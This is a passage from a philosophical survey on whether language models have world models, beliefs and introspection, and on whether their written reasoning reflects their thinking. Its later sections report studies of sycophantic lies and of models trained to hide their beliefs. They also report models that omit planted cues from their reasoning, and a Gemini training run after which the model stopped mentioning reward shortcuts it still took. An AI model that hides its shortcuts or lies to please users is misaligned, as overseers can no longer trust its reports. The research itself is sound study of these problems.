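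All the models did well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. The models did less well on the new measures.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall | Valid routes with a 1% / 10% / 50% chance of a detour at each turn |
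|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 69% / 8% / 0% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 52% / 3% / 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% / 100% / 97% |

For the detours, the researchers replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns that still left a valid route, then let the model continue.

They also tried to draw the street map that each model's directions implied. Their method used real streets where possible and added false ones only when a route couldn't otherwise fit. Even for the model trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors in the model's directions don't explain this, because the map stayed much closer to the real one when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct directions.

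Some of the low scores may reflect the training data as well as the models. Shortest routes never include a legal but wasteful turn, so training a model on them does little to teach it to give such turns any probability, which lowers its score on the distinction test. This doesn't explain the result for the model trained on random walks, which treated different routes to the same place alike only half the time.

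More varied data still made a large difference, as it did for Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both measures and kept making legal moves after the researchers replaced some of its choices. A copy trained on about 112,000 championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and soon made illegal moves after such replacements. Local rules can therefore produce coherent behaviour if training covers enough situations. Li and Webb's networks likewise stored a rule separately from particular tokens only when their training data were varied.

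General language models had similar trouble with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it allowed the same further statements only about a fifth of the time. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53 on this measure. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models, but newer models can be tested for the same gap between solving a puzzle and treating equivalent clues alike.

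### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law of gravitation explained those shapes and also applied to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of positions over time. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1). They then retrained copies of the model on many small sets of examples for new tasks. The correct answers in each task depended only on the system's physical state: its masses, relative positions and velocities. After this retraining, a model that organises its data by physical state should give similar answers for systems in similar states.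 This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

A more specific task was to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After training the model on examples of the true force, the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true physical state as input led to Newton's law every time.

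One could object that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun, so no model could infer the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two examples of the true force from each system they later tested, which left distance as the only unknown that changed. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was still wrong.

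The result is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the model has no world model of any kind, because Kepler had a model of orbits without knowing Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the model failed, uses "world model" only for structures that capture why things happen as well as what happens next. On a structural theory, a model could still represent the shapes of orbits if its predictions depended on them. The tests were for Newton's quantities, so they don't show whether this model does.

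The same method gave mixed results for Othello. On small sets of examples with arbitrary labels, a transformer trained on the game was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board, and worse at giving different answers for different boards. But when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained transformer had evidently learned something about the board that it could use for another task. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello tend to group together boards with the same legal moves, the feature that matters most for predicting the next move.

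They also ran a small test on three general models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. The models' training text surely included Newton's law many times, so they probably failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers rather than lacking it altogether.

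### The same picture from two kinds of network

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley make a related argument about the insides of networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied tiny networks that take the coordinates of a point and give its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

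The evolved and conventionally trained networks had nearly identical outputs but very different internal structures. In a network that had evolved to draw a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest intact. Changing a weight in the conventionally trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's organisation fractured, because the network builds what should be one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, separately in several places. They also call it entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

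They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits how well those models generalise and learn. The experiment doesn't establish this, because training a network to draw one skull favours general structure far less than training it on trillions of words does. But the concept of fractured representation fits Othello-GPT, which uses separate rules for the same pattern on different squares. It also explains why testing a model on a single task can't establish that its representation is coherent. The fractured network draws the skull as well as the orderly one does, and the difference appears only when someone changes the networks or gives them a new task.

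### Looking ahead

The taxi models trained on shortest routes seem to have learned which turn usually comes next on an efficient route, rather than how to plan one. They found the shortest route between places they had never seen paired, but after a wrong turn they often couldn't work out a new route from where they were, as a planner could. Millière and Buckner also find no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves. Looking ahead wouldn't have helped it predict the moves in its training games, because those moves were random.

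Rhyming verse gives a language model a reason to plan ahead. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the units for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they activated units for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

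The last result is the most informative because the words in the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, so a state representing a later word influenced the words before it. This is planning in the sense of choosing a goal and working towards it. It isn't yet evidence that the model tried out several lines and compared them, as Chloe does with her routes, or as a rat may do when its place cells fire offline.

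### A bad map or no map?

People's mental maps are inconsistent too. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people for the direction from San Diego to Reno. Most said north-east, presumably because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is north-west of San Diego. These people still have a representation of the two cities, since a representation must have content in order to be wrong.

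Even a model that fails at compression can have representations. On the classical view, someone can have two symbols for Mark Twain without ever connecting them. Similarly, a model that allows different turns after two routes to the same corner might have two states for that corner, each of which could guide the model correctly on the routes for which training produced that state.

According to structural theories, a closer match between a representation and what it represents should also make its user more successful. The taxi results fit this, since the model with the best coherence scores handled detours best. By the same standard, the models trained on shortest routes have very poor maps of Manhattan, if they have maps at all. A person who is wrong about where Reno is can usually still get home when a street is closed, but a 1% chance of a detour at each turn made almost a third of one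 model's routes invalid.

But the impossible streets may not exist inside the models. Vafa and colleagues inferred them from the directions that the models produced, and any inconsistent set of directions will yield an impossible map. The models might instead have learned many local rules for choosing turns, with no overall map. As Williams argues, a correspondence supports content only if the system exploits it, and the probe that found the current intersection doesn't show that the model used that information. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one on Othello, by changing a model's inner state from one intersection to another and checking whether its next turns were legal at the new one. If they were, the model would represent at least its position, even if the rest of its map were incoherent.

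## Do a model's representations amount to beliefs?

A representation that P counts as a belief that P only if it guides inference and action and has some stability. A novelist can picture a taxi turning onto Broadway in as much detail as the driver does, but only the driver uses the picture to steer. Someone who believes that a museum is closed on Mondays normally still believes it an hour later. A model can therefore represent its position in Manhattan without believing that it is there.

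The difference between representing a claim and accepting it matters for language models because much of the text they process is fiction, quotation or error. A model has to represent a flat-earther's claims to continue their blog post, but this doesn't show that the model accepts them.

### Representation without settled dispositions to act

In the published version of their paper (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions on representation from the main theories. A system's inner states must carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, relying mostly on experiments like the one on Othello.

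Some of these conditions are weaker than what the original theories require. Structural theories also require the system to use the structural match, which the colour experiments did not establish. Training selects a model's states, but applying teleosemantics also requires identifying what it selected them for. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

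They also answer the familiar objections that models lack causal contact with the world, learn only to predict words, and merely memorise. On causal contact, they point out that a barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a fall in air pressure causes both. On memorisation, they cite a small network that learned modular addition, which people use to add hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. Much later it learned a general method and discarded what it had memorised.

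Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about belief and desire, which on nearly every theory also require dispositions to act. One objection is that a language model only produces text. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early ChatGPT model tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. This could be strategy, but we would also expect it from a model whose answers depend on whatever came earlier in the prompt.

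Agents that write software are better evidence of beliefs and goals. They break a task into parts, run tests and revise the plan when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by their beliefs about the code and their goals. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals. That users set the goals seems the least serious complication, since employees also pursue goals that others set. Agents could partly make up for the lack of memory by saving notes and reading them in the next session.

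Another objection rests on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can still adjust to evidence within a conversation. They distinguish occurrent representations, which are in the activations and can change, from dispositional ones, which are in the fixed weights. On Helton's view, a model might therefore have only occurrent beliefs.

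They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to the model. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says varies because it sometimes lies.

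The second reply is risky because it could explain away any inconsistency. Defending it requires a way to find out what the model believes without relying on its output. Interpretationists have little to offer here, since they rely on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier for those who identify beliefs with inner states, because researchers can examine every number inside a model.

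### Four standards for an inner state

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the winnings and may not care about them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to produce its text. The paper sets four standards for such a state.

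| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks mostly true claims as true, on subjects where the model ought to know. | Train a probe on settled facts, then try it on facts outside its training data. |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and ignores differences in wording. | Check that a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low score for "Paris is not in France". |
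| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject. | Train the probe on cities and try it on plants or numbers. |
| Use | The model relies on the state as a believer relies on a belief. | Shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for the rain. |

Each standard can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and people don't meet them perfectly either. Accuracy and use correspond closely to two of Harding's tests, but a representation of grammatical number doesn't have to be coherent or uniform in this sense.

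Passing only an accuracy test or only a coherence test is weak evidence that a model represents truth. Researchers can measure accuracy only on claims that nobody disputes, and on those claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities a model assigns to the two should add up to one. But sorting claims by whether most Westerners believe them is also fairly coherent, and it is not the same as sorting them by truth.

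Use is the hardest to test. If researchers change a model's representation of grammatical number, they know which verb form it should choose. But true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and the two will say opposite things, so researchers can't know what a change of belief should do unless they also know what the model is trying to do.

The standards do not include stability over time. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to persist when new information is introduced within a conversation, but leave open how to test this.

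### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The probes did well even on subjects absent from their training data. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA-30B, an open model, and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

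| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given 50%. The probes in the last column were also trained on the original version of every test statement and on negated statements about the other subject.

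The probes were not tracking truth, but they were not simply ignoring the word "not" either, since that would have put their scores on the negated facts below 20%. They had probably learned a mixture of features that correlated with truth in statements without "not". A second method, which trains a probe only to make its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, also failed to generalise.

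Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler addressed the problem in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in every statement and one that reverses when the statement contains a negation. A classifier that used both directions classified 94% of simple statements correctly.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this pair of directions belongs to one stage of processing. They trained probes at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards. From the fourth layer to the tenth, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored nearly 1 on new statements of that kind and nearly 0 on negated ones. By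 the middle layers, they did well on both. The early layers seem to encode the association between Paris and France, with the effect of "not" added later. This removes much of the original objection, as long as researchers probe the right layer.

Probes trained on lists of two cities also did poorly on longer lists, scoring only 0.57 on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them. This is a failure of uniformity, because the activations did contain information about the right answer, but in a form the first probe couldn't decode. The poor results on sums with three operations are harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't worked out a sum may have no belief about it yet.

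The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just showing it the statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the earlier one. Probes transferred better between subjects too: one trained on sums with two operations ranked facts about cities almost perfectly when the model was asked about them, but poorly when it had only read them. This would be expected if judging a claim differs from understanding it. It also suggests that a state resembling belief may be easier to find when the prompt asks for a judgment.

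In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity across a wider range of subjects in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, at detecting sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user who claimed to have a doctorate endorsed a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie.

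Some of those answers may not have been lies. A model told by an expert that the answer is (A) might come to believe it, and a good belief probe should then mark (A) as the model's belief. The result is therefore clearer evidence against the probes as lie detectors than against a uniform representation of truth. A single probe trained on all the subjects together, including the sycophantic answers, performed well on every one, so at least one direction tracks the researchers' labels across all of them.

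That general direction did poorly on the test of use. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model's activations along various directions while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one subject raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, but the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity seems not to guide the model's answers, and the directions that do guide them are not uniform. Possibly the general direction is a blend of the specific ones that researchers find useful but the model does not use.

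There is better evidence that models use these representations in inference. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, followed by a hypothesis, such as that the children are wet. They then shifted the model's representation of the premise along a truth direction and checked where the representation of the hypothesis fell along that direction. The results suggest that the position of the premise partly determines the position of the hypothesis, much as one belief supports another. But unrelated premises, and even strings of random characters, often moved the hypothesis too, which is a failure of coherence. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better.

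To test a lie detector, researchers need to know what a model believes when it says something false, and they rarely do. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On ordinary tests, in which a prompt tells a model to lie, all four detectors he tried did better on more capable models. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning was right 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers, but Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up there. Whether written reasoning matches a model's inner reasoning is a separate question. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

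On current evidence, therefore, a model's representations meet the standard of accuracy for simple facts and nearly meet the standard of coherence in the middle layers. They only partly meet the standards of uniformity and use, and apparently different internal states do so for each.

### Logging a model's attitudes

A truth probe answers a question about a sentence that a researcher has chosen. In 2025 Chalmers proposed a more ambitious programme, which he calls propositional interpretability. Its goal is a running log of a system's attitudes: what it believes, wants, intends or supposes at each moment. While a model plans a trip to the museum, the log might read:

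| Step | Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | The user gets a workable plan for Monday. |
| 2 | Belief, 95% | The museum is closed on Mondays. |
| 3 | Belief, 99% | The user's ticket is for Monday. |
| 4 | Belief, 80% | The date on the ticket is a mistake. |
| 5 | Intention | I ask the user to check the ticket. |

Most interpretability tools find concepts, and a list of active concepts would not be enough to write this log. "Museum", "closed" and "Monday" could all be active because the model believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, because the user has just asked whether it is, or because the model is writing a story in which it is. They could also be active if the museum were open and the café next door were closed. The log has to record how the concepts combine and what attitude the model takes to the result. Research on how models bind variables to values helps identify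 how the concepts combine, and truth probes might help identify the attitude.

Keeping the log doesn't require assuming that a model has beliefs exactly like a person's. As Millière and Buckner explain, Chalmers is looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which leave out features specific to human belief and desire. The log could include a state that guides inference and action the way a belief does, even if nobody has settled whether the system has a mind.

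A complete log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because there could be endlessly many. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays presumably also believes that it is closed on the first Monday in June, and that no giraffe will enter it that day. Nobody has considered that last proposition, and no brain or network stores a separate state for it. The log could instead include only occurrent attitudes, those that the activations carry at the time, with questions about the rest answered on request. This would make the log finite, but it would leave out most of what people ordinarily call beliefs.

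### How confident is a model?

The percentages in the log also raise the problem of how to measure a model's credences, the philosophical term for how firmly someone believes something. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that the three usual ways of measuring them all fail.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to ask the model. It might answer that it is 80% sure, but software picks the words of that answer partly at random, so another run might produce "90%". Stated confidence still has some value, since models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence from Gabriel Freedman and Francesca Toni that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability. A model would violate them, for example, by giving a claim a 70%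 chance of being true and a 50% chance of being false.

Another way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability p and "no" the rest, the share of "yes" answers at temperature T is

share = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

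If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, it says "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 94% at 0.5 and about 67% at 2. The user can change the temperature without changing the model, so these frequencies can't all be the model's credence. Fixing the temperature at 1 would remove the arbitrariness, but the frequency of "yes" would then only estimate the probability the model gives to that token.

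The third way is to read those probabilities directly, which researchers can often do. But they are probabilities of words, while a credence is about a proposition. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 60% to "Canberra" and 35% to "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra". Its credence is surely not 60%. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of the same answer would help, but the total could still differ from the model's credence. For example, when a model continues a novel whose narrator thinks the capital is Sydney, it should give "Sydney" a high probability whatever it believes.

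The argument shows that none of these numbers is simply a model's credence, but they may still be evidence of it, just as a person's bets and statements are imperfect evidence of theirs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) combines many answers. Researchers ask a model many different questions about each case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and look for a single number that predicts all the answers. One number per case should be enough if the model acts as if it had a credence, but not if its answers depend on how the questions are framed. The method therefore also directly tests for the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein.

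Researchers can also look for credences in a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. Someone who sees only the sequence can't be certain which hidden state the process is in, but can work out the probability of each. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities in the transformers' activations, arranged in the geometric pattern the theory predicted. This method avoids the problem of wording, but researchers must know the correct probabilities in advance, and nobody knows them for most questions people ask a language model.

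### Planting a concept and asking about it

Asking a model what it believes would be more useful if its answers depended on its inner states, but usually nobody can tell whether they do. A model that says it is thinking about bread may be reporting a state or writing what a person would plausibly say. Its ability to predict its own behaviour doesn't settle the question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) points out that this ability might come from general patterns the model has learned and not from access to particular states.

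In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report its own internal states. He told the model that researchers might plant a concept in it, then did so by adding the corresponding pattern to its activations. He asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew the right answer. Anthropic counts a correct report of such an internal state as introspection.

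The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Lindsey considers this a hard version of the task, because the models had not been trained on it and had to detect the concept in a single pass. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the model's answers. Many of the other details in the models' descriptions of their experience were probably made up.

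The 20% success rate has to be compared with the rate of false alarms. If a model also reported an injected thought in 20% of the runs without one, its reports would not be evidence that it had detected anything. Some versions of the models, trained only to be helpful, often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. A model is less likely to name the right concept by luck, but it could do so without detecting the injection, because adding the pattern for bread makes it more likely to write "bread" in answer to almost anything. A model's correct statement that something has been added, made before it names the concept, is therefore stronger evidence than the name.

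Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in two of the largest open models, so it isn't limited to Claude. The follow-up *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* describes the ability as partial, since a model may detect how strong an injection is without identifying where it came from. Lindsey's paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), calls the capacity "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

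These experiments show that a model's report about itself sometimes depends on the state it describes, so such reports are not always just imitation. They give much less reason to trust what a model says about its beliefs. The planted state is a concept, and noticing "bread" is different from knowing whether one believes that the bread is stale. Failing to notice a planted concept wouldn't count against a model having beliefs, since none of the four standards requires a system to know what it believes.

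The results also do not settle whether a model is conscious. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists think introspection is closely related to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion even in people. A car's computer can detect an engine fault and name the faulty part, but hardly anyone takes that as a sign that the car feels something.

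## Is written reasoning the medium of a model's thought?

Many current models write out their working before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers train models to produce it during post-training, often by rewarding correct final answers.

For a classicist, a model's written reasoning is an attractive candidate for a language of thought. An English sentence obviously has parts and a grammar, while it is hard to show that a pattern of activations has either. The model also computes on its sentences, since it uses what it has written to produce the next one. Millière and Buckner describe a strict standard for inference that Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum proposed in 2018. The representations must be built like sentences, and a truth-preserving rule must lead from one to the next whatever their subject. Written steps meet at least the first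 requirement.

The text might instead be an aid to thinking that happens elsewhere, like the pencil and paper someone uses for long multiplication. It can't be the only medium, because a model produces each token through a full pass through its layers, and that pass computes over activations. Fodor argued similarly that children must already have an inner medium to learn their first language. But part of the thinking could still happen in the text. The two possibilities are also more similar than they seem, because Fodor modeled thoughts on the symbols on a Turing machine's tape, which were themselves based on pencil and paper.

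### What the text adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations one after another in a single pass. Suppose a small model can manage two arithmetical operations per pass and has to work out

((((3 + 4) × 2) − 5) × 3) + 1

The first pass computes 7 and then 14. If the model writes "14", that token enters at the bottom layer, and the next pass can compute 9 and then 27. The model writes "27", and a third pass gives the answer, 28.

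The model has to write the number down because a result at the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the text. Attention heads can take information from earlier positions, but only from the layer just below their own.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much writing out intermediate steps helps a model. The number of steps it needs depends on the length of the input.

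| Written steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | It cannot simulate every finite automaton or always tell whether two points in a network are connected. |
| About log n | Little more. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem on which so few steps would help. |
| About n | It can simulate any finite automaton. |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | It can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a fixed power of n. |

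The limits rest on widely accepted but unproved conjectures about computation, and the positive results are for slightly idealised transformers. In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. This shows what the text makes possible with the right weights, but not how trained models use it. The tokens in the proof don't have to form sentences about the problem.

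### Changing the steps

If the text is a medium of thought, the answer must depend on the content of the steps. Changing a step should change the answer in the way the new content implies, unless the model detects the error. A text that fails this test is neither a medium of thought nor an aid to it. Passing doesn't distinguish a medium from an aid such as pencil and paper, since altering a digit in someone's written long multiplication can also change their total.

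Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the working contained 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

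The written reasoning affected answers much more on some tasks than on others. On algebra problems, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, the written steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they changed it less than 10% of the time. Larger models relied less on their steps on most tasks, presumably because they could solve more of the problem in a single pass. Rewording the steps made little difference, and replacing them with dots gave no benefit over answering immediately, so where the text helped, its content seems to have been responsible.

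Newer models, which developers train to reason at length, often reach the right answer even when someone alters their written reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on problems that all of them could solve. They altered each model's reasoning, for example by inserting false facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia, then let the model continue. Most of the models still reached the right answer almost every time.

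What the models wrote after a change suggests that they don't ignore the text. When a paragraph about slavery appeared in the middle of a problem about a two-digit number, one model noted that the paragraph was about the Civil War and returned to the problem. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose after most kinds of change and fell back within about five sentences. Reaching the right answer after a change doesn't show that a model ignored the text, since a person who reads over a long multiplication and catches a slip also gets the right total.

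A change may also have no effect because the reasoning is redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from other steps. But some steps may contribute nothing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers replaced one step with text of the same length from another problem. This lowered accuracy by about two percentage points at a randomly chosen step, but made no measurable difference at one type of step.

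Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording did the most consistent damage, even though it preserved the content. The reworded text lacked phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The models continued in its confident style, and most wrote much less. "Wait" works like an instruction to check the argument, though it adds nothing to the argument itself. A classicist can accept this, since programs contain instructions as well as data, but the literal content of the steps doesn't account for all of the text's effects.

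They also had one model continue reasoning that another had begun, starting about 30% of the way through. A model with 1.5 billion weights usually got the right answer on 65% of problems when it continued its own reasoning, and on 67% when it continued a much stronger model's. The stronger model succeeded on at least 97%, whether it continued its own reasoning or the weaker model's. If the text contained most of the thinking, a better start should have helped the weaker model more.

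Napa, Singh and colleagues found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) that models are poor at detecting edits to their reasoning, and do about as well with another model's reasoning as with their own. People can often tell when someone has altered their notes, because they also remember what they wrote. A model that resumes from an edited text has no such memory, since it recomputes its activations from the new version. In this respect the text is more like the model's memory than like notes on paper.

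### Steps from someone else's maze

Researchers can also use training to test whether the content of the steps matters. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a path, a model wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the most promising one next. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step.

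Some models learned from correct steps. Others learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with the steps shuffled so that each solution followed a search of an unrelated maze. The table gives the share of new mazes each model solved.

| Mazes used in training | Steps used in training | Mazes of the same type | Cave-like mazes of another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10% | 0.1% |
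| Without loops | Correct | 80% | 0% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83% | 12% |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56% | 62% |
| Loops allowed | From other mazes | 89% | 95% |

The irrelevant steps helped at least as much as the correct ones in every case shown. Their meaning can't explain the benefit, because none of the paths these models found followed a valid search of the maze. The extra tokens may have given the models more positions at which to compute. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, but their model had never learned to use them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness, since adding a few irrelevant traces to correct training data made a model worse, while training only on irrelevant traces didn't.

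The experiment shows that written steps can help a model for reasons other than their meaning. It is weaker evidence about models trained on correct steps, which might still have used them. In mazes without loops, 98% of the correct paths found by such a model came after a fully valid search. To find out whether the model relied on that search, researchers would have to change a step while the model was running, as in the television example. These networks were also trained only on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results for a pretrained language model with 8 billion weights.

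The results from reinforcement learning bear more directly on current reasoning models, because developers often train those the same way. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded only correct paths, the model trained on correct steps for mazes with loops improved from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid searches fell from 81% to 43%. Rewarding the answer therefore does not ensure that the steps remain a correct account of how to reach it.

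### Causes that the text leaves out

A model can also write sensible steps but omit what decided its answer. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe training models on questions with planted cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. Training rewarded the answer the cue pointed to, even when it was wrong. The models learned to choose A and write arguments for it, usually without mentioning the professor.

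*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a cue doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful. The paper tests such cases by replacing the whole text with three dots and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, the text contributed to the answer even though it left the cue out. This is a fair defense of the text as one medium of thought. But the cue still has to act through activations to influence what the model writes, so the text is not a complete record of the thinking.

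Google found that training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run that accidentally penalised a model when its written reasoning discussed shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

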